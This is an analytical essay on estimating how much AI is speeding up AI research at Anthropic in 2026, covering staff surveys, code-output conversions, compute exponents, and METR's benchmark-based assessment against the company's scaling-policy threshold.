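A survey can cover all of a person's work, including work that leaves no transcript, but respondents have to imagine how long the work would have taken without AI. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked separately about speed and value. The speed question was how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. The value questions were about what the work was worth to them, their team or their leadership. One was how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another was how many copies of them, all without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

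The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the question. One would expect a lower figure for value if people use AI for many low-value tasks, and METR was surprised that the gap wasn't larger. To show how such tasks can raise the speed figure, it gives the example of an academic who spends four hours a week using AI to build a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Even if AI did not speed up the other 90% of the week, the overall speedup would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30, or 3.9x.

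METR points out that people can interpret the speed question in two ways. They can think of the tasks they would have done without AI, which gives the 1.6x in the earlier example, or of the tasks they do now, which gives the 3.4x. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys have been thinking of the tasks they do now, which would inflate their answers.

Questions about value get closer to what matters for research, but they are harder to answer. Two of METR's value questions should have produced roughly the same number and didn't, so some of the range from 1.4x to 2x comes from wording. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and they may have had unusually strong views about AI. METR's own employees reported the smallest gains of any group. METR leans towards the explanation that they knew about the 2025 trial and had learned to distrust their impressions, but they may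 also have overcorrected or may do different work.

METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. It could examine public results for two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Two other accounts did not fit its sense of what AI agents can do. One person seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but METR thought this increased the quantity of work more than its value. It had too little information to judge the remaining two.

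Looking back to March 2025, the median respondent put the gain in value at 1.3x. This is close to what developers in METR's first trial believed at the time, though measurements showed that AI had slowed them down. The two groups were different people doing different work, so 1.3x may be right for the survey respondents. But the match with earlier self-reports only shows that people's impressions have been consistent.

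### Anthropic's staff estimates

Anthropic's 4x figure is the median answer from a Slack poll of 130 research staff that it ran in March 2026. Anthropic says it asked them how much output they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, compared with working without AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless".

The last condition seems designed to exclude work that people do only because AI makes it quick. If everyone had followed it strictly, the 4x would be comparable to the 1.6x in the example of the 40-hour week. But "kinds of projects" is a loose limit. A researcher who used to make ten charts for a project and now makes a hundred is still doing the same kind of project, and she could well count all hundred as output.

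Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower, because many respondents may not have thought carefully about the definition and METR has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, developers' own estimate of their speedup was about 1.5 times the measured one. If Anthropic's researchers overestimated by the same proportion, their 4x would really be 2.7x. This only illustrates how much the error could matter, since there is no particular reason to expect the same error from different people with much better tools.

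In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research objected in April that almost nothing about the poll was public. It was unclear what Anthropic meant by the figure or how firmly the company believed it. Taken at face value, the claim would imply a very radical situation. Redwood Research still considers careful surveys of employees, managers and leadership one of the best methods available, especially for models that outsiders can't use.

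The October figure of 12x came from informal Slack polls and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. The 4x, 6x and 12x figures do not form a single series, because the polls covered different groups of people and the company summarised the answers in different ways. The March figure is a median for people across the research teams. The Indian Express describes the 12x as an average for users of the best model, whereas Infobae reports it as "up to" 12 times.

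A few very high answers can raise the mean well above the median. If five people answer 1.5x, 2x, 2x, 2x and 8x, the median is 2x and the mean is 3.1x. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's survey of heavy users had a median of 2x and a mean of over 3x, according to a forum post by wunan. Fewer than 20 people took part, so one or two very high answers could account for most of the gap.

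METR gave very little weight to the hasty answers in the October polls but did not dismiss them entirely. In its summary, which thezvi quotes, METR calls the staff's reports "challenging to interpret" but says that interviews and surveys are consistent with AI doubling the pace of progress. They would also be consistent with many other rates, so the polls don't support METR's estimate any more strongly than its other evidence does.

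METR advises AI companies to define carefully what their polls measure, ask about value, and survey managers or people who study productivity, who may judge more soberly than the researchers themselves. It had already asked for larger samples and finer-grained answer options in a separate Anthropic survey on whether AI could replace an entry-level researcher.

### Anthropic's training-code test

Anthropic also has a test whose result doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The company gives each new Claude model the same code for training a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing a set of correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3x as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52x as fast. Anthropic says a skilled person would need four to eight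 hours to reach 4x.

The multiple measures how much faster the program runs, not how much working time Claude saved. A program that used to run for 52 minutes now runs for one. Anthropic reports that a skilled person takes four to eight hours to reach a 4x speedup, but not how long Claude takes to reach the same 4x, so we can't calculate a task speedup. If Claude took half an hour, the task speedup would be between 8x and 16x.

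The company warns that the multiple depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, and that it "should not be read as a real-world training speedup". The same final program would have scored 13x if the test had started with the skilled person's version, which runs for 13 minutes, and 2x if it had started with a version that ran in two minutes. Engineers have usually spent a lot of time optimising the code for a company's large training runs, so there is probably much less left to gain.

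Anthropic considers the comparison between models more informative, because the starting code and the checks stay the same. The rise from 3x to 52x means the later model's program ran about 17 times as fast as the earlier one's, which is strong evidence of progress at this kind of work. The effect on a researcher's week depends on how much of it she spends making code run faster. If she spends two hours out of 40 on it, even a model that did the job instantly would speed up her week's work by only about 1.05x.

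## Converting researcher productivity into research progress

Anthropic's 8x figure refers to code and its 4x figure to the output of individual researchers, while its safety policy sets a threshold for the pace of AI progress. Comparing these three measures requires converting from coding to all of a researcher's work, and then from researchers' output to the progress of the whole laboratory, which also depends on computing power.

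### Faster workers and more workers

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research defines researcher uplift with a hypothetical trade. A company gives up all AI assistance, and in return its employees work *X* times as fast at everything, including meetings, thinking and writing. The uplift is the value of *X* at which the company would be indifferent to the trade. He calls this serial labour acceleration. In a parallel version, the company instead gets *X* times as many employees, with the same mix of skills and knowledge as its current ones.

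Four times as many people are much less useful than people who work four times as fast. If every step of a project depends on the result of the one before, extra staff can't shorten it much, and they also need coordinating. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, takes the square root of the number of workers in its later model, so quadrupling the workforce is worth as much as doubling everyone's speed. The right conversion may change as AI improves, because extra agents contribute more if they coordinate better. Epoch AI proposes treating the ability to divide work, coordinate it and combine the results as a separate input to progress, and gives Anthropic's teams of AI agents as an example.

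A task speedup can understate the uplift as well as overstate it. METR (2026) points out that speed measures don't capture the more valuable tasks that AI makes possible. They also don't account for whether a second completed task is worth as much as the first.

*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) defines the AI Futures Project's research progress multiplier as the number of weeks a leading laboratory would need without AI to make the progress it makes in one week with AI. If it would need five weeks, the multiplier is 5. The definition assumes that the laboratory cannot significantly scale up its computing power, with or without AI. "Without AI" means without AI systems newer than 2024, so the baseline still includes some AI help.

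Their definition covers only algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in how well a laboratory turns computing power into capable models. Models also improve because companies train them on more chips, so a laboratory's algorithms could improve twice as fast without its models doing so. METR (2025) used a broader quantity in a forecasting pilot, defining a 3x acceleration in terms of the growth of "effective compute", which combines training compute with algorithmic efficiency.

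### From coding to the whole job

Under Amdahl's law, the simplest conversion, a researcher who spent half her time coding and now codes eight times as fast works 1.78x as fast overall. Faster coding alone can never bring her to 2x.

The law assumes that a researcher keeps the same mix of work, writing as many lines of code per experiment, meeting and decision as before. Her code output would then grow only as fast as the rest of her work, by less than 2x. As Kwa points out in his July 2026 note, the 8x growth in code per person at Anthropic is impossible under these assumptions if coding used to take half of people's time. Either the mix of work has changed, or much of the new code contributes little to research.

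Kwa starts with the first possibility and uses the Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs. If *M* is the code output multiplier, *b* is the share of time that coding took before AI, and the amount of other work stays the same, the researcher uplift *U* is *M*^*b*. With *M* = 8 and *b* = 0.5, the uplift is the square root of 8, or 2.83x. At this value of *b*, each doubling of code raises total output by only 41%.

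He sets *b* at one half because that was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift depends heavily on this value. It is 1.9x if coding took 30% of the time before AI and 4.3x if coding took 70%. It exceeds 2x only if coding took more than a third of the time.

The Cobb-Douglas function also assumes a particular answer to how well code can make up for other work. A researcher might run twenty cheap trials instead of thinking hard about which one to run, or she might find that more trials are useless without more thinking. A more general formula includes the coding speedup, *g*, and the elasticity of substitution, *σ*:

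*U* = (*b* × *g*^(*σ* − 1) + 1 − *b*)^(1/(*σ* − 1))

When the elasticity *σ* is 0, the formula gives Amdahl's law. As *σ* approaches 1, it becomes Cobb-Douglas, and at higher values code replaces other work more easily. The coding speedup *g* isn't public, but if researchers divide their time in the most productive way, *M* = *g*^*σ* / *U*^(*σ* − 1). Kwa can therefore calculate *g* and the uplift *U* from *M* = 8.

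| Elasticity | Coding speedup needed for 8x the code | Share of time on coding now | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The uplift hardly changes across the table, even though the coding speedups and the share of time people spend coding differ widely. At an elasticity of 0.5, extra code soon loses its value, so people move their time to other work, and coding must become 23 times as fast for them to produce eight times the code. At an elasticity of 2, code can replace so much other work that people spend most of their time coding, and a 4.8x speedup is enough to produce the same amount. A large speedup on code of low marginal value helps about as much as a small speedup on code of high marginal value.

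They balance this closely only because 8 happens to be near *e*², or 7.39. For elasticities near 1, raising *σ* by one unit changes the natural logarithm of *U* by about *b*(1 − *b*) × ((ln *M*)²/2 − ln *M*), which is zero when *M* is *e*². With *b* still at one half, Kwa's equations give less stable answers for other amounts of code.

| Code output multiplier | Uplift at elasticity 0.5 | At elasticity 1 | At elasticity 2 |
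|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.53x | 1.41x | 1.31x |
| 8x | 2.75x | 2.83x | 2.91x |
| 30x | 3.54x | 5.48x | 8.47x |

The method will therefore become less reliable if Anthropic's code output keeps growing. Kwa's extrapolation puts that output above 10x by the end of June.

He still prefers code output to coding speedup as a starting point. If we knew only that coding had become eight times as fast, the uplift would be 2.2x at an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.5x at an elasticity of 2. Code output narrows the range because it also reflects how people chose to spend their time, though this only helps if they made that choice with research in mind.

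Kwa thinks the elasticity is at least 0.5, because lower values imply implausibly fast coding and implausibly little time spent on it. Demirer and colleagues estimated 0.25 from GitHub data. At that value, Kwa's equations imply that coding is about 270 times as fast and takes less than 2% of people's time. The GitHub estimate compares AI output with human effort in producing a software release, so the two elasticities needn't match. A reader of Kwa's note pointed out that someone confident that code can't replace much other work could instead conclude that people at Anthropic are writing more code than is useful for research.

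### How much of the code helps research

AI probably speeds up writing a plotting script more than writing the code for a large training run, where mistakes are expensive. Kwa accounts for this by dividing code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assuming that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code. If researchers used to split their coding time evenly between the two, low-stakes coding is now 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes coding 2.8 times as fast. Kwa finds it plausible that low-stakes code used to take anywhere from 30% to 90% of coding time, and the uplift is 2.66x at 30% and 2.33x at 90%. Under these assumptions, eight times as many lines are worth only 5.4 to 7.1 times as much as the old code.

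Kwa's central estimate is that real code output has grown only 4.4x once padding is removed, which would lower the uplift further, to between 1.84x and 2.08x. None of these figures include any speedup of work other than coding. If AI makes that work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. Overall, Kwa thinks coding agents alone probably give Anthropic's researchers an uplift above 2x, with 2.5x as a reasonable central estimate.

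Kwa presents this as his own opinion, says that others at METR disagree, and notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did. Nate Rush, one of those who disagree, finds an uplift of 2x for a single researcher plausible but thinks Kwa concludes too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, real code output has grown only about 2.5x. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6x.

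A more serious problem is that much of the new code may have nothing to do with research. Anthropic also sells software, such as Claude Code, and its 8x figure covers everyone who merges code. One reader of Kwa's note guessed that most of the extra code is for products. That code could be worth writing because it wins customers, but it would be weak evidence of how fast the company's research is moving. The same reader suspected that people write more code partly because it is a visible sign of productivity, even if it is a poor measure of progress.

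Kwa acknowledges in a footnote that research would be speeding up less if the gains were concentrated in other jobs. The effect could be large. Suppose half of the contributors work on products and half on research, and all used to write the same amount of code. If product staff now write 13 times as much and researchers three times as much, the average is 8x. Applying the same formula to the researchers' 3x gives an uplift of only 1.7x.

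Anthropic could settle much of this by publishing the code output of its research teams separately. Another reader proposed testing for padding by having AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of human and AI code without changing what the programs do. Comparing how much each sample shrank would give a far better padding factor than the one from METR's early 2025 trial.

### Adding computing power

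Research depends on computing power as well as labour, so even a correct figure for researcher uplift doesn't measure research progress. Greenblatt reasons that if employees worked *X* times as fast and had *X* times as much computing power for experiments, research would go *X* times as fast. If only the employees speed up, the gain must be smaller. His best guess is that the pace of research is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, where labour means serial uplift.

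If computing power stays the same, Kwa's 2.83x uplift in researcher productivity speeds up research by a factor of 2.83^0.55, or 1.77. Doubling the pace of research would require a 3.52x uplift.

Greenblatt also makes an adjustment that Kwa leaves out. He attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to better algorithms and one-third to larger training runs, which researchers don't enlarge by working faster. An uplift of 4x therefore makes research about 2.15 times as fast, but overall AI progress only about 1.75 times as fast. Kwa's uplift of 2.83x makes overall progress 1.5 times as fast. Doubling overall progress takes an uplift of 5.3x, compared with 3.5x without the adjustment.

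The exponents are uncertain. Greenblatt considers labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, with the compute exponent equal to one minus the labour exponent. The table applies his method across that range.

| Labour exponent | Pace of research at 2.83x uplift | Pace of research at 4x uplift | Uplift needed to double research | Uplift needed to double overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
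| 0.3 | 1.37x | 1.52x | 10x | 21x |
| 0.55 | 1.77x | 2.14x | 3.5x | 5.3x |
| 0.7 | 2.07x | 2.64x | 2.7x | 3.7x |

A laboratory with a true uplift of 4x could thus be making well under twice as much progress, or more than twice as much, depending on the exponent. The choice of exponent affects this result more than anything in Kwa's calculation about the elasticity between coding and other work.

These multipliers hold computing power fixed, but companies keep buying more of it. Kwa says compute is tripling every year, which by itself would multiply the effective input to research by about 1.6 each year. If a company's compute grew eightfold in two years while its researcher uplift reached 3.52x, its research would go 5.1 times as fast. The research progress multiplier would be 2x, because the rest of the gain would come from the added compute.

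### What is known about the exponent

Greenblatt's exponents are judgements rather than measurements. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, offers a way to connect such an exponent to an observable quantity, the share of research spending that goes to machines. In his economic model, people do some of the many research tasks and machines do the rest. A small improvement in the machines speeds up progress in proportion to their share of spending. If machines account for 60% of spending, making them 1% more productive speeds up progress by 0.6%.

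The same equation implies that the exponent on labour is labour's share of spending. A laboratory that spent two dollars on computing for every dollar on researchers would have a labour exponent of about a third. A 4x uplift would then make research about 1.6 times as fast. This assumes that the laboratory divides its budget sensibly and that researchers can't easily get more chips than the budget allows.

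The rule is exact only for small changes. Jones assumes that each task is a bottleneck for the others, so further improvement to the same input helps less and less. Under that assumption, an exponent that is correct for a 10% gain in researchers' productivity could overstate the effect of a fourfold gain. Greenblatt expects a constant exponent to work reasonably well if labour and compute each grow by less than about 30x, so the two approaches differ most at the high uplifts that matter for safety thresholds.

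In interviews for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, AI researchers considered a company that replaced each employee with 30 digital copies thinking 30 times as fast, a 900-fold increase in labour. The interviews suggest that computing power for experiments would probably become a bottleneck, but that so much labour could also get significantly more out of the same chips through better experimental design, better choice of projects and smaller-scale trials. These possible gains are a reason not to set the labour exponent very low.

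Kokotajlo and Lifland also expect progress to speed up much less than labour. They imagine a "superhuman coder", a system that could run 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers, each doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best programmer. They guess that coding as a whole would go about 100 times as fast but algorithmic progress only 5 times as fast, because people would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next.

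Under Amdahl's law, a 5x speedup would be possible only if coding had taken about 80% of the research cycle. Kokotajlo and Lifland reach 5x by adding up several benefits, including more flexible use of a company's chips across projects. They warn that the forecast relies heavily on intuition, so their figure is better treated as an informed guess than as independent support for any exponent.

### Anthropic's conversion from 4x to under 2x

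The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's April 2026 report on its tests of the model, cites a survey of technical staff that gave a geometric mean productivity uplift "on the order of 4×" compared with no AI. (A few very high answers raise a geometric mean less than they raise an ordinary average.) The company nevertheless concluded that overall progress was less than twice as fast. Its policy treats a doubling of the pace of AI progress, caused by the automation of AI research, as one way of crossing a capability threshold.

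Anthropic reasons that gains on individual tasks don't carry over fully to research progress, because research also depends heavily on computing power and promising ideas need testing at scale. It combined the 4x productivity uplift with its "best estimates of the elasticity of progress to researcher output" and got a progress multiplier below 2x. It adds that reaching 2x this way would take an uplift roughly ten times as large, or about 40x. The card doesn't give the elasticity or the formula.

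We can still estimate what those two statements imply. If progress equals uplift raised to a constant exponent, and a 40x uplift gives 2x progress, the exponent is about 0.19 and the present 4x uplift makes progress about 1.3 times as fast. If researchers instead stop work while experiments run, and that waiting took 49% of project time before the uplift, a 40x uplift again gives 2x progress, but 4x gives 1.6x. Anthropic's "below 2×" therefore probably means between 1.3x and 1.6x, if the company took the survey's 4x as its starting point.

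An exponent of 0.19 is well below the range Greenblatt considers plausible, and he is very sceptical of the claim that 2x is ten times further off. He estimates the required uplift at about 5x, and his understanding is that it would be about 8x under the AI Futures Project's model. He suggests that Anthropic may be using an internal model that leads to less cautious conclusions than the public ones. If so, he thinks it should publish that model or let outsiders review it privately.

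Part of the disagreement may come from the meaning of Anthropic's 4x. Greenblatt's 5.3x and the AI Futures Project's 8x refer to faster workers. If Anthropic's staff were instead describing something like four times as many workers, their 4x would equal only a 2x increase in speed under the square-root rule. Doubling overall progress would then take 28 times as many workers by Greenblatt's figures and 64 times as many by the AI Futures Project's. Anthropic's 40x lies between them. The card doesn't indicate that the company reasoned this way, but its estimate would be much less surprising if it had.

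In the first weeks of internal use, Anthropic staff made several claims that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. When the company followed up, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different in kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. The company acknowledges some selection bias, since it followed up only positive claims. These findings support the explanation that staff overestimate their uplift more than the explanation that a true 4x uplift would produce so little progress.

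Greenblatt thinks the 4x figure itself is far too high. With low confidence, he puts serial uplift at Anthropic at about 1.55x, or 1.75x for research engineering alone. By his conversion, 1.55x makes research about 1.3 times as fast and overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. He and Anthropic agree that the company was below 2x in April, but he concludes this mainly because he doubts the survey, while Anthropic mainly discounts the effect of productivity on progress. If uplift kept rising, their methods would give different answers. A true uplift of 6x would put Anthropic past the 2x threshold by Greenblatt's conversion but still far below it by the company's own.

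## Measuring acceleration from the models' own rate of improvement

Converting researcher productivity into the pace of progress requires an exponent that nobody has measured. Another approach is to measure the pace directly from how fast a laboratory's models improve. If they now improve twice as fast as they used to, the pace has doubled, but it is harder to determine how much of the increase is due to AI.

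### From benchmark scores to a rate ratio

The method needs one score per model. A single benchmark isn't enough, because early models fail almost all of it and later ones pass almost all of it, so it can't distinguish between models of similar ability at either end. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, estimating their difficulty and the models' ability together, which puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic has its own version, the AECI, which it can apply to its unreleased models.

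An analyst plots each model's score against its date, picks a breakpoint, and fits one line to the models before it and another to the models after. Each line's slope is the number of points gained per year, and the rate ratio is the later slope divided by the earlier one. Suppose a laboratory's models gained 10 points a year until October 2025 and have gained 19 a year since. The rate ratio is 1.9x, which means the models now improve as much in one year as they previously did in nearly two.

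This assumes that the index spaces tasks correctly by difficulty, so that a point is the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. If the index places the hardest tasks too far apart, a recent model that solves a few more of them gains too many points, and the later slope comes out too steep.

Comparing slopes also reveals an acceleration late, because the later line needs several models and the research behind each was done months earlier. METR shortened the delay by dating models from the day most Anthropic employees could use them. Brinsa considers this one of the most useful details in METR's assessment, since a model may be in use inside the company long before the public hears of it. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic said in a share-sale filing of 2 November that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until after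 it had happened.

### What Anthropic's policy requires

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has two routes to its threshold for automated research: a replacement criterion and one based on the pace of improvement across models, which Ajeya Cotra calls "dramatic acceleration". The policy, as Zinner quotes it, counts the pace as doubled when one year brings progress that would take "two years at baseline", and distinguishes this from doubling researchers' productivity.

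According to Zinner, Anthropic measures its present pace against two baselines. One is how fast it thinks it would now be moving if AI added little to the research, and the other is its quickest sustained stretch of past progress in which AI played no large part. The first comparison is a research progress multiplier and the second is a rate ratio. Requiring both presumably keeps the company from declaring a doubling just because its progress had previously been slow.

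It must be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, though AI need not cause all of it. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues, so a single leap that then levelled off would not count. The threshold applies when Anthropic will "observe or expect" the doubling, so a forecast can be enough to meet it.

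### The figures from April to November 2026

In the Mythos Preview system card of April, Anthropic put the acceleration below 2x. By November there were several more figures.

| Date | Source | Figure or verdict |
|---|---|---|
| April | Mythos Preview system card | Below 2x |
| August | Risk report, public version | Below 2x |
| August | Risk report, private version | 1.97x, by METR's calculation from one indicator |
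| September | Opus 5.5 system card | At least 1.5x |
| By early November | Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7x |
| 5 November | METR's assessment | 1.9x |
| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 system card | This model does not meet the threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic's share-sale filing | Threshold met, on expectation |

METR derived the August figure of 1.97x from what Anthropic calls leading indicators, which should show an acceleration before benchmark scores do. The September figure of 1.5x is a minimum, so the drop between the two doesn't mean that progress slowed.

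The two versions of the August report differed mainly in tone. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and that the company thought this more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that the true factor could plausibly exceed two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". According to KSL, METR concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration at the time. METR was less critical about the threshold itself. It thought a crossing by mid-July was plausible, but most of the researchers involved, at both METR and Anthropic, leaned toward thinking it had not happened by then.

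thezvi takes the 1.5x from the Opus 5.5 card, published about six weeks before METR's assessment. The 1.7x and the 1.9x are closer relatives. Infobae reports METR's explanation that its own figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that METR accepted no payment, only free access to Anthropic's models, which it used mostly to analyse the data.

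METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's internal models and records of how efficiently the company trains them. It also had figures for training compute, headcount, code output and spending on AI agents, and it held about fifteen interviews. It did not ask to try the unreleased models itself and was not given the chance. Anthropic withheld some information it considered too sensitive, but gave METR frequent meetings with two researchers who METR believes know the most in the company about measuring acceleration.

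METR estimated from the AECI scores that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Based on all the evidence, METR judged the acceleration to be about 2x for well-specified tasks, compared with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. It would not have been surprised by a true figure nearer 1.3x or 3x. Most, but not all, of the team shared this judgement.

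METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. Anthropic's compute did keep growing, though, which contributed to the slope both before and after the breakpoint. If larger training runs supplied a third of the earlier progress, in line with Greenblatt's estimate, they would account for about 3.3 points a year in both periods of the example. The contribution of better algorithms would then have risen from 6.7 points a year to 15.7, or 2.35x. A 1.9x increase in the models' rate of improvement could therefore reflect a considerably larger increase in the rate of algorithmic progress, which is what the AI Futures Project's multiplier measures.

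METR sent Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted parts of it, including METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks and the forecasts for future models. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it, which they did. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Someone who read the full report might therefore still have disagreed with METR, but readers of the redacted version can't tell which interpretation METR chose or why.

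### What moves the figure

The measured acceleration depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic had three recent unreleased models, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to the Indian Express, their training runs ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Epoch AI can only build its index from models that outsiders can test, and its trend for public models shows much less sign of a change in pace. As thezvi concedes, someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump at Mythos and otherwise the same rate as before.

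The philosopher Toby Ord thinks that a one-off jump in ability explains a good part of METR's result too. Mythos came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. After allowing for it, Ord estimates an acceleration of about 1.4x from the same scores. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds ever better successors), Rodriguez calls this the strongest objection she has seen.

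In the example, a one-time jump of 9 points on top of the usual 10 would give 19 points in the first year, the same as a lasting rise in the rate to 19 points a year. Only data from later models can separate the two cases. If the jump was the only change, the next year brings 10 points, and the fitted slope falls as that year's models are added, whereas a lasting acceleration brings another 19. Ord's reading is in between, with steady progress of 14 points a year plus a jump of 5.

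The newer unreleased models are some evidence against a pure jump. Adding them raised the estimate from 1.7x, the figure in the Haiku 5.5 card, to 1.9x. If progress had jumped once at Mythos and then returned to its old pace, adding them should have lowered the estimate. METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. But they can't rule out Ord's mixture of jump and acceleration, because many different trend lines could fit three models over a few months.

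Ord's argument and METR's finding about compute could both be right, although they seem to conflict. METR's finding concerns the pace of growth. A company's training compute can grow at a steady pace over several years and still reach its models in large steps, and Ord's argument concerns one of those steps.

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies instead that the benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part of its evidence that Anthropic left unredacted. Rodriguez adds that METR said the redacted evidence made it take the doubling more seriously. This weakens Ord's objection for readers who trust METR's judgement, but other readers can't check the redacted evidence for themselves.

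The estimate also depends on the assumed distribution of difficulty across tasks. The interval of 1.5x to 2.8x accounts only for error in each model's score. When METR varied the difficulty distribution, it got estimates from 1.1x, which is almost no acceleration, to 2.9x. Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Rodriguez writes that almost every version of the analysis, including those that used other benchmarks or left out some models, still gave around 2x. Both descriptions can be accurate if the extreme values are rare, but the published interval clearly understates the total uncertainty.

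Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR's figure falls to 1.4x when the analysis includes models from other developers. Ord's 1.4x is a separate result. Rodriguez gives two explanations from METR. Anthropic may have been catching up with its rivals, in which case its steep slope would reflect its earlier position more than AI's help. Or its models may be less tuned to the benchmarks than its rivals' models, which would make its progress look smaller than it is when they are compared. Bot Mutiny describes the first explanation differently, saying that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated. The economist Karthik Tadepalli examined the question with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced by it.

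The ratio divides by the growth rate in the baseline window, so an unusually slow baseline inflates the result. METR suspects that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 was unusually low. If a more typical pace would have been 12 points a year instead of 10, the same 19 points would give 1.6x. The policy's comparison with the fastest extended progress guards against this error, but METR's headline figure does not use it.

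An index built from benchmarks covers tasks with gradable answers. It could overstate acceleration if models improve quickly at these tasks but slowly at deciding which research to pursue. It could also understate acceleration. METR observes that scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. METR's summary (translated into German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*) also notes that the AECI has at times grown more slowly than the models' real-world effects, which METR gives as one reason to think the acceleration might be larger than estimated.

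### How much of the increase AI caused

METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration, a figure that Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) also reports. The estimate is a subjective judgement with no confidence interval, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share.

Some of the evidence that AI contributed to the speedup is public. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip certain experiments because each took a day or two to write, but now try far more ideas. Another said the company had found promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. But one researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speedup.

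Rodriguez also points to timing, since the slope changes around October 2025, about when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR believes other causes played a large role in late 2025. Her stronger argument is that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but can't explain why it lasted. That argument works well for a breakthrough, whose benefits run out, but less well for hiring, since the extra staff keep contributing every year. METR had the headcount data to test this, but readers of the public report don't have it.

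METR had a reason to expect no acceleration. New improvements tend to get harder to find, and progress depends heavily on growth in compute. Without faster compute growth, a marked speedup would therefore need a remarkable increase in some other input, such as AI labour.

The increase from 1x to 1.9x is 0.9, and if the 80% figure is right, AI accounts for 0.72 of it. If only AI had changed since the baseline period, the laboratory would now be progressing 1.72 times as fast.

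METR's definition also allows a second calculation, which compares today's pace with what it would be without AI's contribution. The 80% is AI's share of the acceleration since the baseline period, so the other causes alone would have raised the pace to 1.18x. Dividing 1.9 by 1.18 gives 1.61x. The right calculation depends on whether the question is how much AI has contributed since the baseline or what effect losing that contribution would have today.

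| Rate ratio | If only AI had changed | Today's pace compared with losing AI's added contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3x | 1.24x | 1.23x |
| 1.9x | 1.72x | 1.61x |
| 2x | 1.80x | 1.67x |
| 3x | 2.60x | 2.14x |

Neither column is quite a research progress multiplier, because Claude was already helping in the baseline period. If AI made research 1.25 times as fast on average during those months, the baseline pace without it would have been 0.8 rather than 1. Other causes have since added 0.18, so the laboratory's current pace would be 0.98 without any AI, compared with 1.9 with it. The research progress multiplier is then 1.9 / 0.98, or about 1.94x, slightly above the rate ratio.

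| AI speedup during the baseline period | Rate ratio | Research progress multiplier now |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9x | 1.6x |
| 1.1x | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| 1.25x | 1.9x | 1.9x |
| 1.5x | 1.9x | 2.2x |

The same measured slopes are therefore compatible with a multiplier above or below 2x. Removing the effect of hiring and other causes lowers the figure, while adding back the help that AI already gave in 2024 and 2025 raises it. The rate ratio equals the multiplier only if these two corrections cancel out.

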